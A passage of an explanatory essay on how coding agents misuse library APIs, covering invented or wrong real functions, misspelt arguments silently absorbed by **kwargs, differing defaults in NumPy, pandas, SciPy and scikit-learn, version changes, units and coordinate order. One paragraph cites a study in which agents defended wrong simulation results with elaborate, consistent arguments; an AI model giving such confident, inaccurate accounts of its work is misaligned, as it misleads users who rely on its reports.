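Early training cutoffs don't fully explain why the gap grows for recent versions. GPT-5.5's training data runs to December 2025 and Sonnet 4.6's to August 2025, after the release of every version in the benchmark, yet both did worse on evolving functions in newer releases. Cipollone and colleagues think the cause is how much code using each version existed when the models were trained. They didn't measure that amount, but the explanation fits what researchers know about rare facts.

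A language model learns to predict the next piece of text, and training reduces its average error over all the training data, so a function that appears thousands of times influences the model far more than one that appears five times. The survey *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that models retain infrequent facts less reliably and often invent an answer when they lack one. Programs use library functions very unevenly. *Tail-aware N-version Machine Learning Models for Reliable API Recommendation* (2026) gives `List.add` and `String.equals` as examples of methods that appear in all kinds of programs. Methods from one specialised library appear in far fewer projects, and systems that learn to recommend methods are less accurate on them.

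Jain, Kwiatkowski and colleagues measured the effect for library calls in *On Mitigating Code LLM Hallucinations with API Documentation* (2024). Their benchmark, CloudAPIBench, contains 622 short Python tasks, each requiring a particular call to an Amazon or Microsoft cloud service. They counted how often each function appears in The Stack v2, a large public collection of code for training models. To test whether the model's call matched the real signature, they used a dummy function with the same arguments.

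| Model | Common functions (over 100 appearances) | Medium (11 to 100) | Rare (0 to 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 93.7% valid | 78.7% | 38.6% |
| DeepSeekCoder-33B | 90.2% | 70.0% | 34.8% |
| StarCoder2-15B | 88.8% | 57.3% | 24.7% |

GPT-4o solved 90.2% of HumanEval, a set of general programming problems, so poor programming doesn't explain its score on rare functions. The true error rates could be higher, because a call with acceptable arguments but wrong values would pass the rare-function test.

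These models are now several generations old. Later studies don't repeat the count of appearances in training data, so the table can't be updated from them, but they give more evidence about the cause. *Knowledge-Graph-Driven Data Synthesis for Low-Resource Software Development* (2025) studied HarmonyOS, Huawei's operating system, which has little public code. After extra training on questions and code made from the documentation, the small model Qwen2.5-Coder outperformed GPT-4o, which had no such training. GPT-4o could probably program well enough but didn't know the functions.

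Training on a library's source code isn't enough to teach a model how to use the library. *To See is Not to Master* (2026) gave two small models extra training on a library's source code, pairing each function's name, signature and description with its implementation. In every setting reported, the models then used the library worse than before. This may be why models have trouble remembering a published but little-used library. The training data may include its source code but few programs that call it.

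### Whether a model can tell that it is guessing

Checking every library call would spare an agent from having to notice gaps in its own knowledge, but checking only the doubtful calls makes more sense, provided that something identifies them. Cipollone and colleagues point out that a model may write hundreds of calls in one file in a single pass. Most of them will be right, each lookup takes an extra step, and irrelevant documentation can mislead a model that remembered correctly.

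Jain and colleagues measured a model's confidence in a function call by the lowest probability it assigned to any token, or small unit of text, in the function's name. Across a range of models, calls with higher confidence were more often valid, so low confidence may be a useful signal to check the documentation. They then built a system that fetched documentation when confidence was below 0.8 or the function didn't exist. With GPT-4o, the system fetched documentation for 3.4% of the common functions and 50.6% of the rare ones.

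So token probabilities sometimes indicate that a call is doubtful, even if the agent doesn't use them. That weakens the third premise for function names, but not for defaults. Jain and colleagues left arguments out of their measure because low confidence in an argument may only mean that several values would be acceptable. And if a call omits an argument, leaving it at its default, there are no token probabilities to check for that argument.

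A model can also detect that it needs a tool and still not call one. In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) gave four small models a calculator for arithmetic and a search tool for factual questions. They counted a tool as necessary for a question if the model answered incorrectly at least once in ten attempts without it. The models failed to use the tool on 24% to 75% of the arithmetic questions where it was necessary, and on 57% to 74% of the factual ones.

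The researchers then trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes a question. The classifiers could often predict whether the model needed a tool. Most of the mismatches between need and behaviour, which included unnecessary tool calls as well as missing ones, occurred when the model failed to act in line with this internal signal. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) also found, in tests across 18 environments, that the need for a tool could be read from a model's internal state. Prompting the model to consider whether it needed a tool gave only coarse control over what it did.

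Other experiments show the same kind of poor judgement in models' behaviour. Models that decided when to search the web did better on average than models without search, but *To Call or Not to Call* (2026) found their decisions far from optimal on individual questions. In *Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026), a model that coordinated several tools without first reasoning often stopped at a plausible guess from memory and never verified it.

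Cheng and colleagues did not test models on code, and their largest model had eight billion parameters, so their percentages may not carry over to current coding agents. Still, the results expose a weakness in the original argument, which depends on an agent looking things up once it notices a gap. These models often didn't. An agent may therefore leave a call unchecked even when the model has some internal sign that the call is doubtful.

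### Reading the installed code, and remembering more

The problem is probably less serious than claimed, because agents can read the installed code instead of the documentation, and newer models recall libraries much more accurately than older ones did.

Gao and Chen's figures support the first point. After a failure, agents began by reading or searching code in 43% of cases, about eight times as often as they turned to documentation. That may be sensible. *Compact Documentation for Coding Agents* (2026) tested a small model on coding tasks with and without a written description of the code. The description helped when it contained something the code didn't show, such as the author's intent, but made no difference when it only restated code the model could already read, including a real 423-line file.

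However, Gao and Chen don't separate library code from the project's own code, and their 43% applies to cases where something had visibly failed. It doesn't show that agents inspect a library's source when a call runs without trouble.

Being able to check also doesn't guarantee a better answer. In Misra and colleagues' tests, Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet had access to the internet and a terminal, and each problem stated the library version. It solved 48.8% of the problems, the same share as Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved in a single attempt without tools. Running the code did help. The researchers tested three other models, each with three search tools, with and without a sandbox for running programs against the right libraries. The sandbox raised the score in eight of the nine combinations. For example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with DuckDuckGo went from 41.7% to 55.3%. These models are old, but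 the pattern is what we would expect, because running the code exposes errors that produce an error message but not silent ones.

There is stronger evidence that models' memory is improving. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5, the share of recalled PyTorch arguments that were anachronistic or invented fell from 38.5% to about 13%, and both models already have successors. If the trend continues, agents will misremember fewer calls to widely used libraries, whether or not they check.

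The remaining mistakes may be harder to notice, however, because more of them are real functions, which, unlike invented ones, may run without an error. When asked to name evolving NumPy functions from their descriptions, GPT-4.1 invented 8.1% of its answers and gave the wrong real function in 19.1%. For GPT-5.5, the figures were 1.5% and 11.1%. Real functions rose from 69% of the wrong answers to 87%. Their share also rose in the code-completion task for NumPy and in both tasks for SciPy. For PyTorch, it doubled when naming functions and stayed level when completing code.

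## Wrong entry points and argument names

An invented name usually stops the program, as the misspelt `prices.sort_value` does, but a call to the wrong existing function usually runs. For example, `prices.sort_index(ascending=False)` sorts the table of products by row label instead of price. If the rows have the usual numbering, they come out in the reverse of their order in the original file, with every row and column still present.

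There are exceptions both ways. A wrong function may raise an error because it can't take the arguments the agent gave it, and Python accepts some names that don't exist. Suppose a solver reads its iteration limit from a field called `max_iterations`. On most Python objects, the line `solver.max_iteration = 500` creates a new field with the misspelt name, and the solver keeps its old limit.

### Import errors

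Majdoub and colleagues found errors in 84 of the 100 generated files they examined. Most of these errors are in import lines, which load a library or part of one, and would normally raise an exception. The researchers classified the errors by reading the code. The last column of the table adds what Python normally does in each case.

| Error | Errors | Files | What Python does |
|---|---|---|---|
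| Imports a real component from the wrong place | 93 | 81 | Stops at the import line |
| Uses a component without importing it | 79 | 54 | Stops on reaching the line that uses it |
| Imports something that never existed | 28 | 25 | Stops at the import line |
| Imports an outdated interface | 17 | 17 | Depends on what the installed version still supports |
| Imports something and never uses it | 11 | 9 | Runs, usually without harm |

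The first three types make up 200 of the 228 errors, or 88%. Even these can stay hidden for a while. A missing import, for example, causes no error until the program reaches the line that needs it, and that line may seldom run.

The 84% therefore mainly measures crashes. Majdoub and colleagues then gave five models 300 tasks of the same kind. When GPT-5 wrote the code directly, it made 168 library-related errors, 49 of which involved outdated interfaces. Retrieving documentation first and checking the imports afterwards reduced the total to 104. The study counted a file as correct if it compiled and met the library's usage requirements. Compiling a Python file only checks its syntax, so a call with a wrong argument name would compile.

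### Real functions that do a different job

*Identifying and Mitigating API Misuse in Large Language Models* (Zhuo, He and colleagues, 2025) tested how three models complete library calls: StarCoder-7B, Qwen2.5-Coder-7B and GitHub Copilot. The study took 3,000 Python calls and 3,000 Java calls from public repositories and hid part of each one. In one task, the model saw the code before the call and the arguments after it, and supplied the function's name. For example, given `requests.`, a gap and `(url)`, it should write `get`. In the other task, the model saw the function's name and supplied the arguments. Each model did both tasks for every call, which gave 36,000 answers in total.

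If an answer differed from what the human programmer had written, it went into a pool from which two annotators drew cases to label by hand. They sorted the misuses into four categories:

- Intent misuse: the function exists but doesn't do what the code needs.
- Hallucination: the model invents a function or argument.
- Missing item: the model leaves out a function or argument that the call requires.
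- Redundancy: the model adds a call or argument that the code doesn't need.

The paper reports 6,701 labelled cases in its summary but 1,200 in its description of the method. A later 10% sample from two of the models contains 524 misuses, which fits 6,701 better.

The next table shows the results for Python, as percentages of the labelled answers.

| Label | Names: StarCoder | Names: Copilot | Names: Qwen | Arguments: StarCoder | Arguments: Copilot | Arguments: Qwen |
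|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent misuse | 30.4 | 25.0 | 23.6 | 7.4 | 6.0 | 6.5 |
| Hallucination | 40.9 | 33.0 | 29.4 | 31.3 | 25.0 | 23.0 |
| Missing item | 3.0 | 7.7 | 8.1 | 26.5 | 29.0 | 25.4 |
| Redundancy | 5.3 | 7.0 | 6.4 | 14.8 | 12.0 | 10.7 |
| Acceptable after all | 20.4 | 27.3 | 32.5 | 20.0 | 28.0 | 34.4 |

These percentages cover only the answers that differed from the human code, so they overstate how often a model goes wrong. Qwen's function name matched the original in 85.4% of the Python cases. If the labelled answers are typical of the other 14.6%, about 3.4% of all its answers named a real but unsuitable function and 4.3% named an invented one. The same calculation gives 7.4% and 10.0% for StarCoder, and 9.1% and 12.0% for Copilot. Current models are much better than these three, which date from 2024 or earlier.

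One case of intent misuse came from a program that looks for the point farthest from a reference point. The original code used `magnitude` to get the length of a vector. The model instead wrote `np.abs`, a NumPy function that removes the minus sign from each number in an array. For the vector [3, −4], `np.abs` returns [3, 4], but the length is 5. Whether this mistake raises an error depends on the code that follows. If the next line takes the largest value in the result, it gets 4 and the program continues. If the next line compares the whole array with a number in an `if` statement, NumPy raises an error.

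The model probably used `np.abs` because mathematicians write both the absolute value of a number and the length of a vector between vertical bars, and because `np.abs` is common in programs. The name suits the surrounding words, and the model predicts the next word without testing the function on a vector. Zhuo and colleagues didn't investigate the cause, but the example fits Cipollone and colleagues' suggestion that models fall back on common functions.

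Categories other than intent misuse can also include silent errors. An invented function stops a Python program, and a Java compiler rejects it before the program starts. But a missing argument stops the program only if the function can't run without it. A redundant call often has no effect, as in a Java example that adds `initialize()` after `loadNow()` has already done the initialising. The hallucination category also includes real functions and arguments that the task doesn't require, and these may well run. The researchers had only snippets, without the surrounding projects, and ran none of the code.

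Reviewing the code with another model may not help much. Zhuo and colleagues gave three larger models 100 snippets that contained no misuse and asked them to repair any misuse they detected. GPT-4o correctly left 3% of the snippets unchanged and the other two models left none, so a report of misuse was almost no help in identifying faulty code. With a staged prompt that defined the four categories of misuse and made the model explain its finding before proposing a fix, GPT-4o left 84% unchanged and the other two left 67% and 46%.

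### Guesses carried over from other libraries

Agents also guess names from libraries they know better. Saucer (2026), in *Writing Agent Skills for an Open Source Project*, describes how the developers of DataFusion's Python package, a tool for querying tables, watched agents write code for it and recorded the mistakes. Saucer gives the hypothetical example of an agent that writes `foo.create(exists_ok=True)` for a method with no such argument. Saucer attributes the mistake to other Python functions, such as `os.makedirs` for creating folders, that have an argument for cases where the thing being created may already exist.

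The argument to `os.makedirs` is `exist_ok`, without the second "s". An agent that remembered what the argument does but wrote `exists_ok` would get an error too.

An invented argument like this one is usually loud, but another of Saucer's examples is silent. To combine two conditions in DataFusion, a programmer has to use the symbol `&`. Agents tend to use Python's ordinary word `and`:

```python
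products.filter((col("price") > 10) and (col("stock") > 0))
```

In Python, `A and B` returns `B` if `A` counts as true. Here `A` is an object that describes a condition, and Python counts most objects as true regardless of what they describe. The filter therefore receives only the second condition, and the output includes products that cost less than 10. With `or`, it would receive only the first condition. pandas objects raise an error when used this way, so an agent with plenty of pandas experience may have learned to expect an error from this mistake.

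DataFusion also converts unquoted column names to lower case. An agent that requests column `MyCol` gets an error that no field named `mycol` exists, which at least makes the problem visible. The developers had already warned human users about both behaviors in the online guide.

Some wrong guesses came from the project itself. When Saucer asked agents where an odd pattern came from, they surprisingly often pointed to an old example script or a description that still used a function's former name. An agent's account of its own reasons isn't always reliable, but a maintainer can check whether the old script exists.

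### How Python accepts a wrong argument name

Python normally rejects an argument name that a function doesn't have. The exception, according to Python's *More Control Flow Tools*, a chapter of the official tutorial, is a function whose last parameter has two stars in front of it. That parameter collects every named argument that matches nothing else. This smoothing function, which replaces each value with the average of its neighbourhood, has one:

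```python
def smooth(values, window=5, **options):
    half = window // 2
    return [sum(values[max(0, i - half):i + half + 1]) / window
            for i in range(len(values))]
```

`window` sets how many points to average, and the function treats points beyond the ends of the list as zero. Suppose an agent wants to average over three points but remembers the argument as `win`:

```python
smooth([0, 0, 10, 0, 0], win=3)
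```

Python handles the call in these steps:

1. It gives the list to `values`, the first parameter.
2. It looks for a parameter called `win` and finds none.
3. Because the signature ends in `**options`, it stores the argument there, as `{"win": 3}`. Without `**options`, it would stop with a `TypeError`.
4. It has no value for `window`, so it uses the default of 5.
5. It runs the function, which never reads `options`.

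The middle value of the result is (0 + 0 + 10 + 0 + 0) / 5 = 2.0. With `window=3`, it would have been (0 + 10 + 0) / 3 = 3.33.

The full result is [2, 2, 2, 2, 2] instead of [0, 3.33, 3.33, 3.33, 0]. Both lists have five numbers that add up to 10, like the original data, so a check on the length or the total would pass. The agent can't find out whether `win` is the right name by running the call, because `banana=3` would also run and give the same answer.

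Looking up the signature would have shown `window=5`, which is enough to correct this call. In real libraries, the signature may not be enough, because developers often use a parameter like `**options` to pass settings to a second function, whose signature lists the valid names. A type checker, which examines code without running it, has the same limitation if the first function's signature doesn't specify the allowed names. The program may or may not stop, depending on how the second function handles an invalid name.

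### Libraries that reject, warn about or ignore unknown names

The official documentation of widely used Python libraries shows all three reactions, and some libraries have changed from one to another. The charting library Matplotlib became stricter. Its *API Changes for 3.0.0* records that `Axes.margins`, which sets the space around the data, used to ignore unknown arguments and now raises a `TypeError`. According to Debian's *Removals*, a copy of Matplotlib's release notes, `savefig`, which writes a chart to a file, later changed in the same way, so a misspelt argument that had no effect in an old version stops the program in a new one.

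Matplotlib's function for setting the horizontal axis limits takes `left` and `right`. It also accepted `xmin` and `xmax` as undocumented names for the same arguments. If a caller passed both pairs, `xmin` and `xmax` silently overrode `left` and `right`.

SciPy went from ignoring unknown options to warning about them in at least part of the library. In 2012, its `minimize()` function, which searches for the lowest value of a formula, silently accepted misspelt options. Virtanen (2012), in a message to SciPy's developers titled *minimize(): being strict on options*, proposed an error or a warning and gave a reason to prefer the warning: people often try several solvers in turn, each with its own options, so an error would interrupt them whenever an option didn't apply. SciPy's *optimize.linprog highs*, the page for a current solver of linear problems, documents a warning that lists all unused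 options.

How XGBoost, a library that trains prediction models, responds to an unknown parameter depends on the interface the program uses. According to the XGBoost documentation, the `validate_parameters` setting produces a warning about unknown parameters and is on by default in Python, in R and on the command line, but off everywhere else. In EXGBoost, which makes the library available in the Elixir language, turning the setting on produces an error instead of a warning, according to the EXGBoost documentation.

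A user moving from R to Python complained on GitHub that XGBoost had accepted a made-up parameter called `lala`. The user had also found that the same setting is called `learning_rate` in one of XGBoost's Python interfaces and `eta` in another. A language model that has seen a lot of code for both could easily write the wrong name for the interface in use. If the interface ignores that name, XGBoost trains at the default learning rate.

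A coding agent can easily overlook a warning, because the program still finishes and reports success, and the warning may be one line among hundreds. The warning may also never appear. XGBoost's `verbosity` setting controls its messages, and an agent that sets it to 0 to shorten the output will probably suppress the warning too.

Other libraries ignore unknown names by default. Pydantic, which checks that data has the expected fields, discards any extra ones unless the programmer sets its `extra` option to `'allow'` or `'forbid'`. So if a program misspells the name of an optional field, Pydantic discards the value and the field keeps its default. Transformers, Hugging Face's library for language models and similar systems, lets a program change settings as it loads a model's configuration. It ignores any name that isn't a setting, though the caller can ask it to return the unused names.

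A few functions ignore unknown arguments by design. PyTorch has a component that returns its input unchanged, which a developer can put where a neural network would normally have a working layer. It accepts unknown argument names so that the developer can swap the layer without rewriting the rest of the call. The example in PyTorch's *Identity* passes it a number and two arguments called `unused_argument1` and `unused_argument2`, and it ignores all three.

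### Arguments in the wrong order

An agent can also pass arguments by position and get their order wrong. Python can't detect that two numbers have been swapped. For example, `math.atan2` calculates the angle of a point and takes the vertical coordinate first. For a point 2 across and 1 up, `math.atan2(1, 2)` gives the correct angle, which is 26.6 degrees after conversion from radians. Most people write the horizontal coordinate first, and an agent that does the same would call `math.atan2(2, 1)` and get 63.4 degrees, a wrong but plausible angle.

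Swapped arguments are easier to catch when they have different types. If a function expects a table and then a column name, it will usually fail when it tries to use the column name as a table. A type checker can find that swap before the program runs, but it can't detect swapped coordinates that have the same type. Sometimes the wrong order produces an empty result. In the Python tutorial, `range(3, 6)` produces 3, 4 and 5. Swapping the arguments to get `range(6, 3)` produces no numbers and no error, so a loop over it does nothing.

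Naming the arguments removes the risk of swapping them, if the function allows it. A library's developers can require names by putting a star before the arguments in the function's signature, as pandas does in `sort_values`, or forbid names by putting a slash after the arguments. The Python tutorial recommends the slash where the names have no real meaning or the developers want to enforce the order. `math.atan2` forbids names, so a caller has to remember that the vertical coordinate comes first.

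Zhuo and colleagues have no category for swapped arguments, so their study gives no rate for this mistake.

### Correct names with corrupted values

Even when an agent knows exactly which argument to use, it can corrupt the value while passing it. In *DrugCoding*, Hu, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this in drug discovery. They compared their own agent, also called DrugCoding, with OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code and Moonshot AI's Kimi on 1,250 conversations in which a user asks for calculations on molecules. Each agent received a description of the available tools and their arguments, so it didn't have to remember any names.

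The researchers tested each agent with seven language models, for 8,750 runs per agent. A run passed only if the agent chose the right tools in the right order and every argument value matched the reference exactly.

| Agent | Failed runs | Only the arguments were wrong | Wrong tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| DrugCoding | 232 | 132 | 14 |
| Codex | 1,040 | 611 | 60 |
| Claude Code | 1,133 | 590 | 60 |
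| Kimi | 1,290 | 573 | 63 |

Most of the remaining failures were crashes or answers that the scoring program couldn't read. For the three general agents, runs with only wrong arguments made up about 7% of all runs and were about nine or ten times as common as runs with a wrong tool.

Most of the damaged values were molecules written in SMILES, a text notation in which each character stands for an atom, a bond or part of the structure. Codex altered a SMILES string in 494 calls that went to the right tool. In one conversation from a smaller test, two scientific agents, Claude Science and Rosalind Workbench, each added two characters to the end of a 44-character string. Another conversation included an editing mask, a list of 36 ones and zeros that had to be passed with the molecule. Codex passed 37 entries and Claude Code passed 38.

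Because Hu and colleagues scored the calls without running the tools, their results don't show how many of these errors would have been silent. A chemistry program will usually reject a string with an unmatched bracket, but if the altered string is still valid, the program will calculate the properties of a different molecule. A tool could easily check the length of a mask, but a mask of the right length with one wrong digit would pass that check.

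The comparison may also favor DrugCoding, since DrugCoding's developers ran the comparison and had to adapt the other agents to the benchmark. In the smaller test, which used newer models on the 128 hardest conversations, Claude Science failed 13 of 384 runs and Rosalind Workbench failed 15. Wrong arguments alone accounted for four of Claude Science's failures and eight of Rosalind Workbench's.

Looking up a function's signature can correct a misremembered name but not a miscopied value. An agent that writes code can avoid copying errors by loading the molecule from the user's file into a variable and passing that variable to the function, so the model never retypes the value. Similarly, in DrugCoding, ordinary software fetches the stored molecule when the model requests a calculation. This may explain DrugCoding's lower error count, but Hu and colleagues didn't test it separately from the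 agent's other features.

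## Defaults, units and conventions left unstated

An omitted argument is harder to spot than a miscopied molecule, which appears in the call, where someone can compare it with the user's file. The call still runs and passes a type checker without the argument. To notice a problem, a reviewer has to know that the argument exists, know its default, and realise that the task needs a different value.

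Programmers also leave out such arguments. *An Empirical Study of API Misuses of Data-Centric Libraries* (2024) found that missing arguments were the second most common type of data-dependent misuse, at 19%. *AI-Generated Code Issues* (2026), which drew on repository histories, conversations with models and interviews with developers, counted 32 cases in which a model called the right function with the wrong arguments. The paper suggests that models may mix up the conventions of libraries that do similar jobs. Its count leaves out errors that nobody noticed.

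### One calculation, two defaults

The standard deviation measures how widely numbers spread around their mean. The numbers 2, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 7 and 9 have a mean of 5. Their squared distances from it are 9, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 4 and 16, which add up to 32. The next step is to divide 32 by something and take the square root:

```python
values = [2, 4, 4, 4, 5, 5, 7, 9]
np.std(values)             # square root of 32/8 = 2.0
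pd.Series(values).std()    # square root of 32/7 = 2.138
```

Both functions divide by *N* − `ddof`, where *N* is the number of values and `ddof` defaults to 0 in NumPy and 1 in pandas. Dividing by *N* gives the spread of these eight values, while dividing by *N* − 1 is usual when the values are a sample from a larger population, because a sample tends to lie closer to its own mean than to the population's.

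By default, pandas gives a larger standard deviation than NumPy, by a factor of √(*N*/(*N* − 1)) for *N* values. The difference is 0.05% for a thousand values, 7% for eight and 22% for three, and experimenters often have only three repeats of a measurement.

Users can miss a difference even when it is documented. *Numpy vs. Pandas* (2017), a blog post, reports that its writer had used both libraries for a long time before discovering the difference, although the pandas developers had documented it "at least three times".

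### Four ways to get a default wrong

An agent can write `pd.Series(values).std()` by mistake for four different reasons, and the line looks the same each time.

| What went wrong | In this example | What would have corrected it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent never considered the default | It doesn't think about the divisor at all | Anything that raises the question |
| It remembered the default wrongly | It thinks pandas divides by *N*, as NumPy does | The signature, which shows `ddof=1` |
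| The default changed between versions | Suppose pandas changed `ddof`, and the agent remembers the old value | The signature from the installed version |
| The default doesn't suit the task | It knows the default, but the eight numbers are the whole population | Facts about the data and the purpose |

Looking up the documentation corrects a wrong or outdated memory. If the agent never considered the default, a lookup helps only if the agent sees why the argument matters. The documentation also can't show whether the default suits the data.

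Asking the agent why it chose the default may not help. *False Summit and Silent Drift* (2026), a study of models that write physics simulations, describes agents that defended wrong results with sophisticated, consistent arguments, and further prompting only made those arguments more elaborate. It also describes unverified values that enter a simulation early and persist into later stages because nothing requires anyone to check them again.

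*CompMat-Bench* (Zhang, Felix and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 94 tasks from 15 published studies in computational materials science. In some tasks, the agent prepares the input files for a long simulation without running it. One such task involved a bilayer, a material made of two very thin sheets. The calculation needed a correction for van der Waals forces, the weak attraction between the sheets. The program leaves this correction out by default, and all four agents examined closely failed to add it.

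The four agents used only three models because one model ran in two harnesses. Zhang and colleagues attribute the omission to implicit knowledge, because the manuals the agents had don't state that the correction is needed. Their explanation is consistent with an agent never having considered the setting, although the files alone can't rule out the other explanations. With detailed instructions, the best of the nine models in the full study passed 92 of the 94 tasks.

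### Defaults that can change a conclusion

A t-test compares the means of two groups. It produces a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if the two populations had the same mean. Researchers often call a difference significant if the p-value is below 0.05.

SciPy's function for the two-sample t-test, `ttest_ind`, assumes by default (`equal_var=True`) that both populations have the same variance (the square of the standard deviation). Setting `equal_var=False` runs Welch's test, which drops that assumption. In an example from the documentation, one group has 500 random numbers from a population with mean 5 and standard deviation 10, and the other has 100 from a population with mean 8 and standard deviation 20. The default gives a p-value of 0.0046 and Welch's test gives 0.064, so only the default result is significant at the usual 0.05 level.

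The two tests differ in their standard error, the amount by which the difference between the means would typically vary by chance. With the populations' standard deviations, the calculation is:

- Default: the pooled variance is (499 × 10² + 99 × 20²) / 598 = 149.7, so the standard error is √(149.7 × (1/500 + 1/100)) = 1.34.
- Welch: the standard error is √(10²/500 + 20²/100) = 2.05.

Most of the uncertainty comes from the small group, which has the wider spread. The pooled variance gives more weight to the large group, so the default standard error is about a third too small. If the two populations had the same mean, the default test would still give a significant result about 20% of the time, rather than the intended 5%. In SciPy's example the means do differ, so the default test correctly detects a difference but overstates the evidence for it. The choice hardly matters with 500 numbers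 in each group, as in another example on the same page, where the p-values are 0.1019 and 0.1020.

R, a language for statistics, runs Welch's t-test by default, not Student's. The user who posted *Default t test in R is Welch's test, not Student's* to a mailing list hadn't noticed this before. An agent that translates a t-test from R to Python and leaves the equal-variance option at its default therefore switches from Welch's test to Student's.

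Logistic regression estimates the probability of a yes-or-no outcome. According to the reference page for scikit-learn's *LogisticRegression*, "regularization is applied by default". Regularisation adds a penalty for large coefficients, which often improves predictions on new data. The argument `C` sets the penalty's strength and defaults to 1.0. Smaller values make the penalty stronger, and `C=np.inf` turns it off.

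Suppose ten patients receive one gram of a drug and eight recover, while only two of ten untreated patients recover. The odds of recovery are 8 to 2 with the drug and 2 to 8 without it, so the odds ratio is 4 / 0.25 = 16. With the default penalty, the drug's coefficient *w* is the solution of

10 / (1 + e^(−*w*/2)) + *w* = 8.

The lone *w* on the left comes from the penalty, which lowers *w* from 2.77 to 1.36 and the odds ratio, e^*w*, from 16 to 3.9.

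The model's estimated chance of recovery for treated patients falls from 80% to 66%. Both are above 50%, so the model still predicts recovery for each of them and its accuracy doesn't change. A user who wants to predict recovery may therefore never be affected, but one who wants to report the size of the drug's effect gets a badly wrong number.

### Defaults that changed between versions

Before scikit-learn 0.22, the same code would have given an odds ratio of about 3.5. The default solver, the method that finds the coefficients, was then `liblinear`, which also penalises the intercept (the part of the formula that sets the baseline odds). Version 0.22 changed the default to `lbfgs`, which doesn't penalise the intercept.

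That release also changed the default `gamma` for support vector machines, another kind of prediction model, from `'auto'` to `'scale'`, according to *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026). This argument controls how far the influence of each training example reaches. The old setting is 1 divided by the number of input columns, and the new one also divides by the variance of the data. For data with a variance of 100, `gamma` became 100 times smaller in every program that did not set it.

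*Unboxing Default Argument Breaking Changes in 1 + 2 data science libraries* found 93 changed defaults in scikit-learn, NumPy and pandas. Among more than 500,000 programs that use these libraries, the changes affected 35% of those using scikit-learn and 0.13% of those using NumPy. A similar study of JavaScript packages, *Towards Better Comprehension of Breaking Changes in the NPM Ecosystem* (2024), found 203 changes to what happens when the caller omits a value.

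A model is unlikely to learn about these changes from example programs, because a call that omits `gamma` looks the same before and after version 0.22. The difference appears only in the documentation, the library's source code and the results.

Even when a test fails, the error message may not identify the library as the cause. *Who Broke Me?* (2026) describes a chat-bot plugin that used the JavaScript library lodash to pick three random cafés. After an upgrade, lodash ignored the number three and returned a single café. The call still ran, but the plugin ended up with an empty list and failed six tests, whose error messages named only the test file.

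Some future changes to default behavior won't appear in a function's signature. In the upcoming scikit-learn 1.10, the default solver for logistic regression is `'auto'`, and the documentation warns that the solver it selects "may change without a deprecation warning". An agent could read the signature correctly and still not know which solver will run, though the fitted model records it in `solver_`.

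Version 1.10 also begins to replace `C` with `alpha`, which equals 1/`C`. An agent that remembers `C=0.01` as a suitable setting and writes `alpha=0.01` gets a penalty 10,000 times too weak. If the agent sets `alpha` and also sets `C` to a non-default value, scikit-learn ignores `alpha`.

### Units, signs and coordinate order

The odds ratio in the drug example also depends on the unit of the dose. If the table records doses as 0 and 1,000 milligrams instead of 0 and 1 gram, the coefficient per milligram is so small that the penalty hardly affects it. The odds ratio for the full dose then returns to about 16, with the same patients, code and defaults.

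Libraries assume units as well as default values, but a function's signature usually doesn't show the units. In pymatgen, a Python library for materials science, `Lattice.cubic(a)` describes a crystal whose repeating cell is a cube with edge length `a`. The signature shows only the argument's name and that it is a number, but pymatgen treats it as a length in ångströms (tenths of a nanometre). For silicon, the edge is 5.43 ångströms, or 0.543 nanometres. `Lattice.cubic(0.543)` runs, but the cell it describes has a thousandth of the right volume.

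*MatToolBench* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 204 tasks with ten materials-science tools. In 80 of the tasks, the agent writes Python scripts that query databases or analyse crystal structures. Some scripts by one model, Doubao-seed-1-8, gave lattice parameters (the dimensions of a crystal's repeating unit) in nanometres instead of ångströms. These scripts ran without an error but produced wrong output and scored zero. The researchers don't report how many scripts made this mistake.

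MatToolBench detected the wrong unit because it compares most results with reference answers, using a 0.1% tolerance for two of the databases. The agent saw only the program's printed output, error messages and exit status, none of which showed that the unit was wrong.

The benchmark also tested how agents perform when they have to remember a library's conventions. Its prompts normally include one example call for each database. Without the examples, GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 15% to 0% on the Materials Project database, and from 85% to 75% on OPTIMADE, which has a standardised query language. The samples are small, and 15% is probably only three tasks, but Wu and colleagues reasonably conclude that examples help most with niche or changing conventions.

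LAMMPS, a program that simulates the motion of atoms, lets the user choose a system of units at the top of the input file. Holbrook, Verduzco and Strachan (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-generated code for domain-specific languages*, asked eight models to write scripts simulating a projectile hitting a target at 2 kilometres per second. Many scripts set the speed to 2000, which would be right in metres per second. But the simulation used "metal" units, which measure speed in ångströms per picosecond, so the correct value was 20, and 2000 meant 200 kilometres per second. Some scripts also used a lattice constant of 1 ångström, a placeholder that doesn't fit the metal. Only 13 of the 80 scripts for this task ran at all, so many of the scripts with these errors also had others that stopped them from running.

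A later LAMMPS script by Claude Sonnet 4.6 passed a syntax check and a ten-step trial run, but its simulation box was 3.3 times too large in each direction because the script multiplied by the lattice spacing one extra time. LAMMPS measures regions in lattice spacings by default, so an agent that calculates the size in ångströms without changing that setting would get this result. An expert found the error by reviewing the script.

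In *Can LLMs Do Rocket Science?* (2026), inconsistent units and coordinate systems were the most pervasive source of error when models tried to plan spacecraft trajectories. The models often mixed units from the problem statement with an outside library's default units without converting them.

Sign conventions are also missing from most signatures. `ttest_ind(a, b)` subtracts the mean of `b` from the mean of `a`, so the statistic in the earlier example is −2.84. Swapping the groups reverses the sign but leaves the default p-value unchanged. In a one-sided test, the order also changes the p-value. With `alternative='less'`, it is 0.0023 for `ttest_ind(a, b)` and 0.9977 for `ttest_ind(b, a)`.

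Errors in coordinate order can be just as hard to see. People usually give latitude before longitude, but GeoJSON, a common format for map data, puts longitude first. Paris is at latitude 48.9 and longitude 2.4, and swapping the two moves it to the Indian Ocean off Somalia. For Los Angeles, the swap gives a latitude of −118, which doesn't exist, so a program that checks the range will catch it.

### When the user never specified the choice

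Suppose a user gives an agent the eight numbers from the earlier example and asks for the standard deviation. The agent happens to use pandas and reports 2.138. Whether that counts as an error is debatable.

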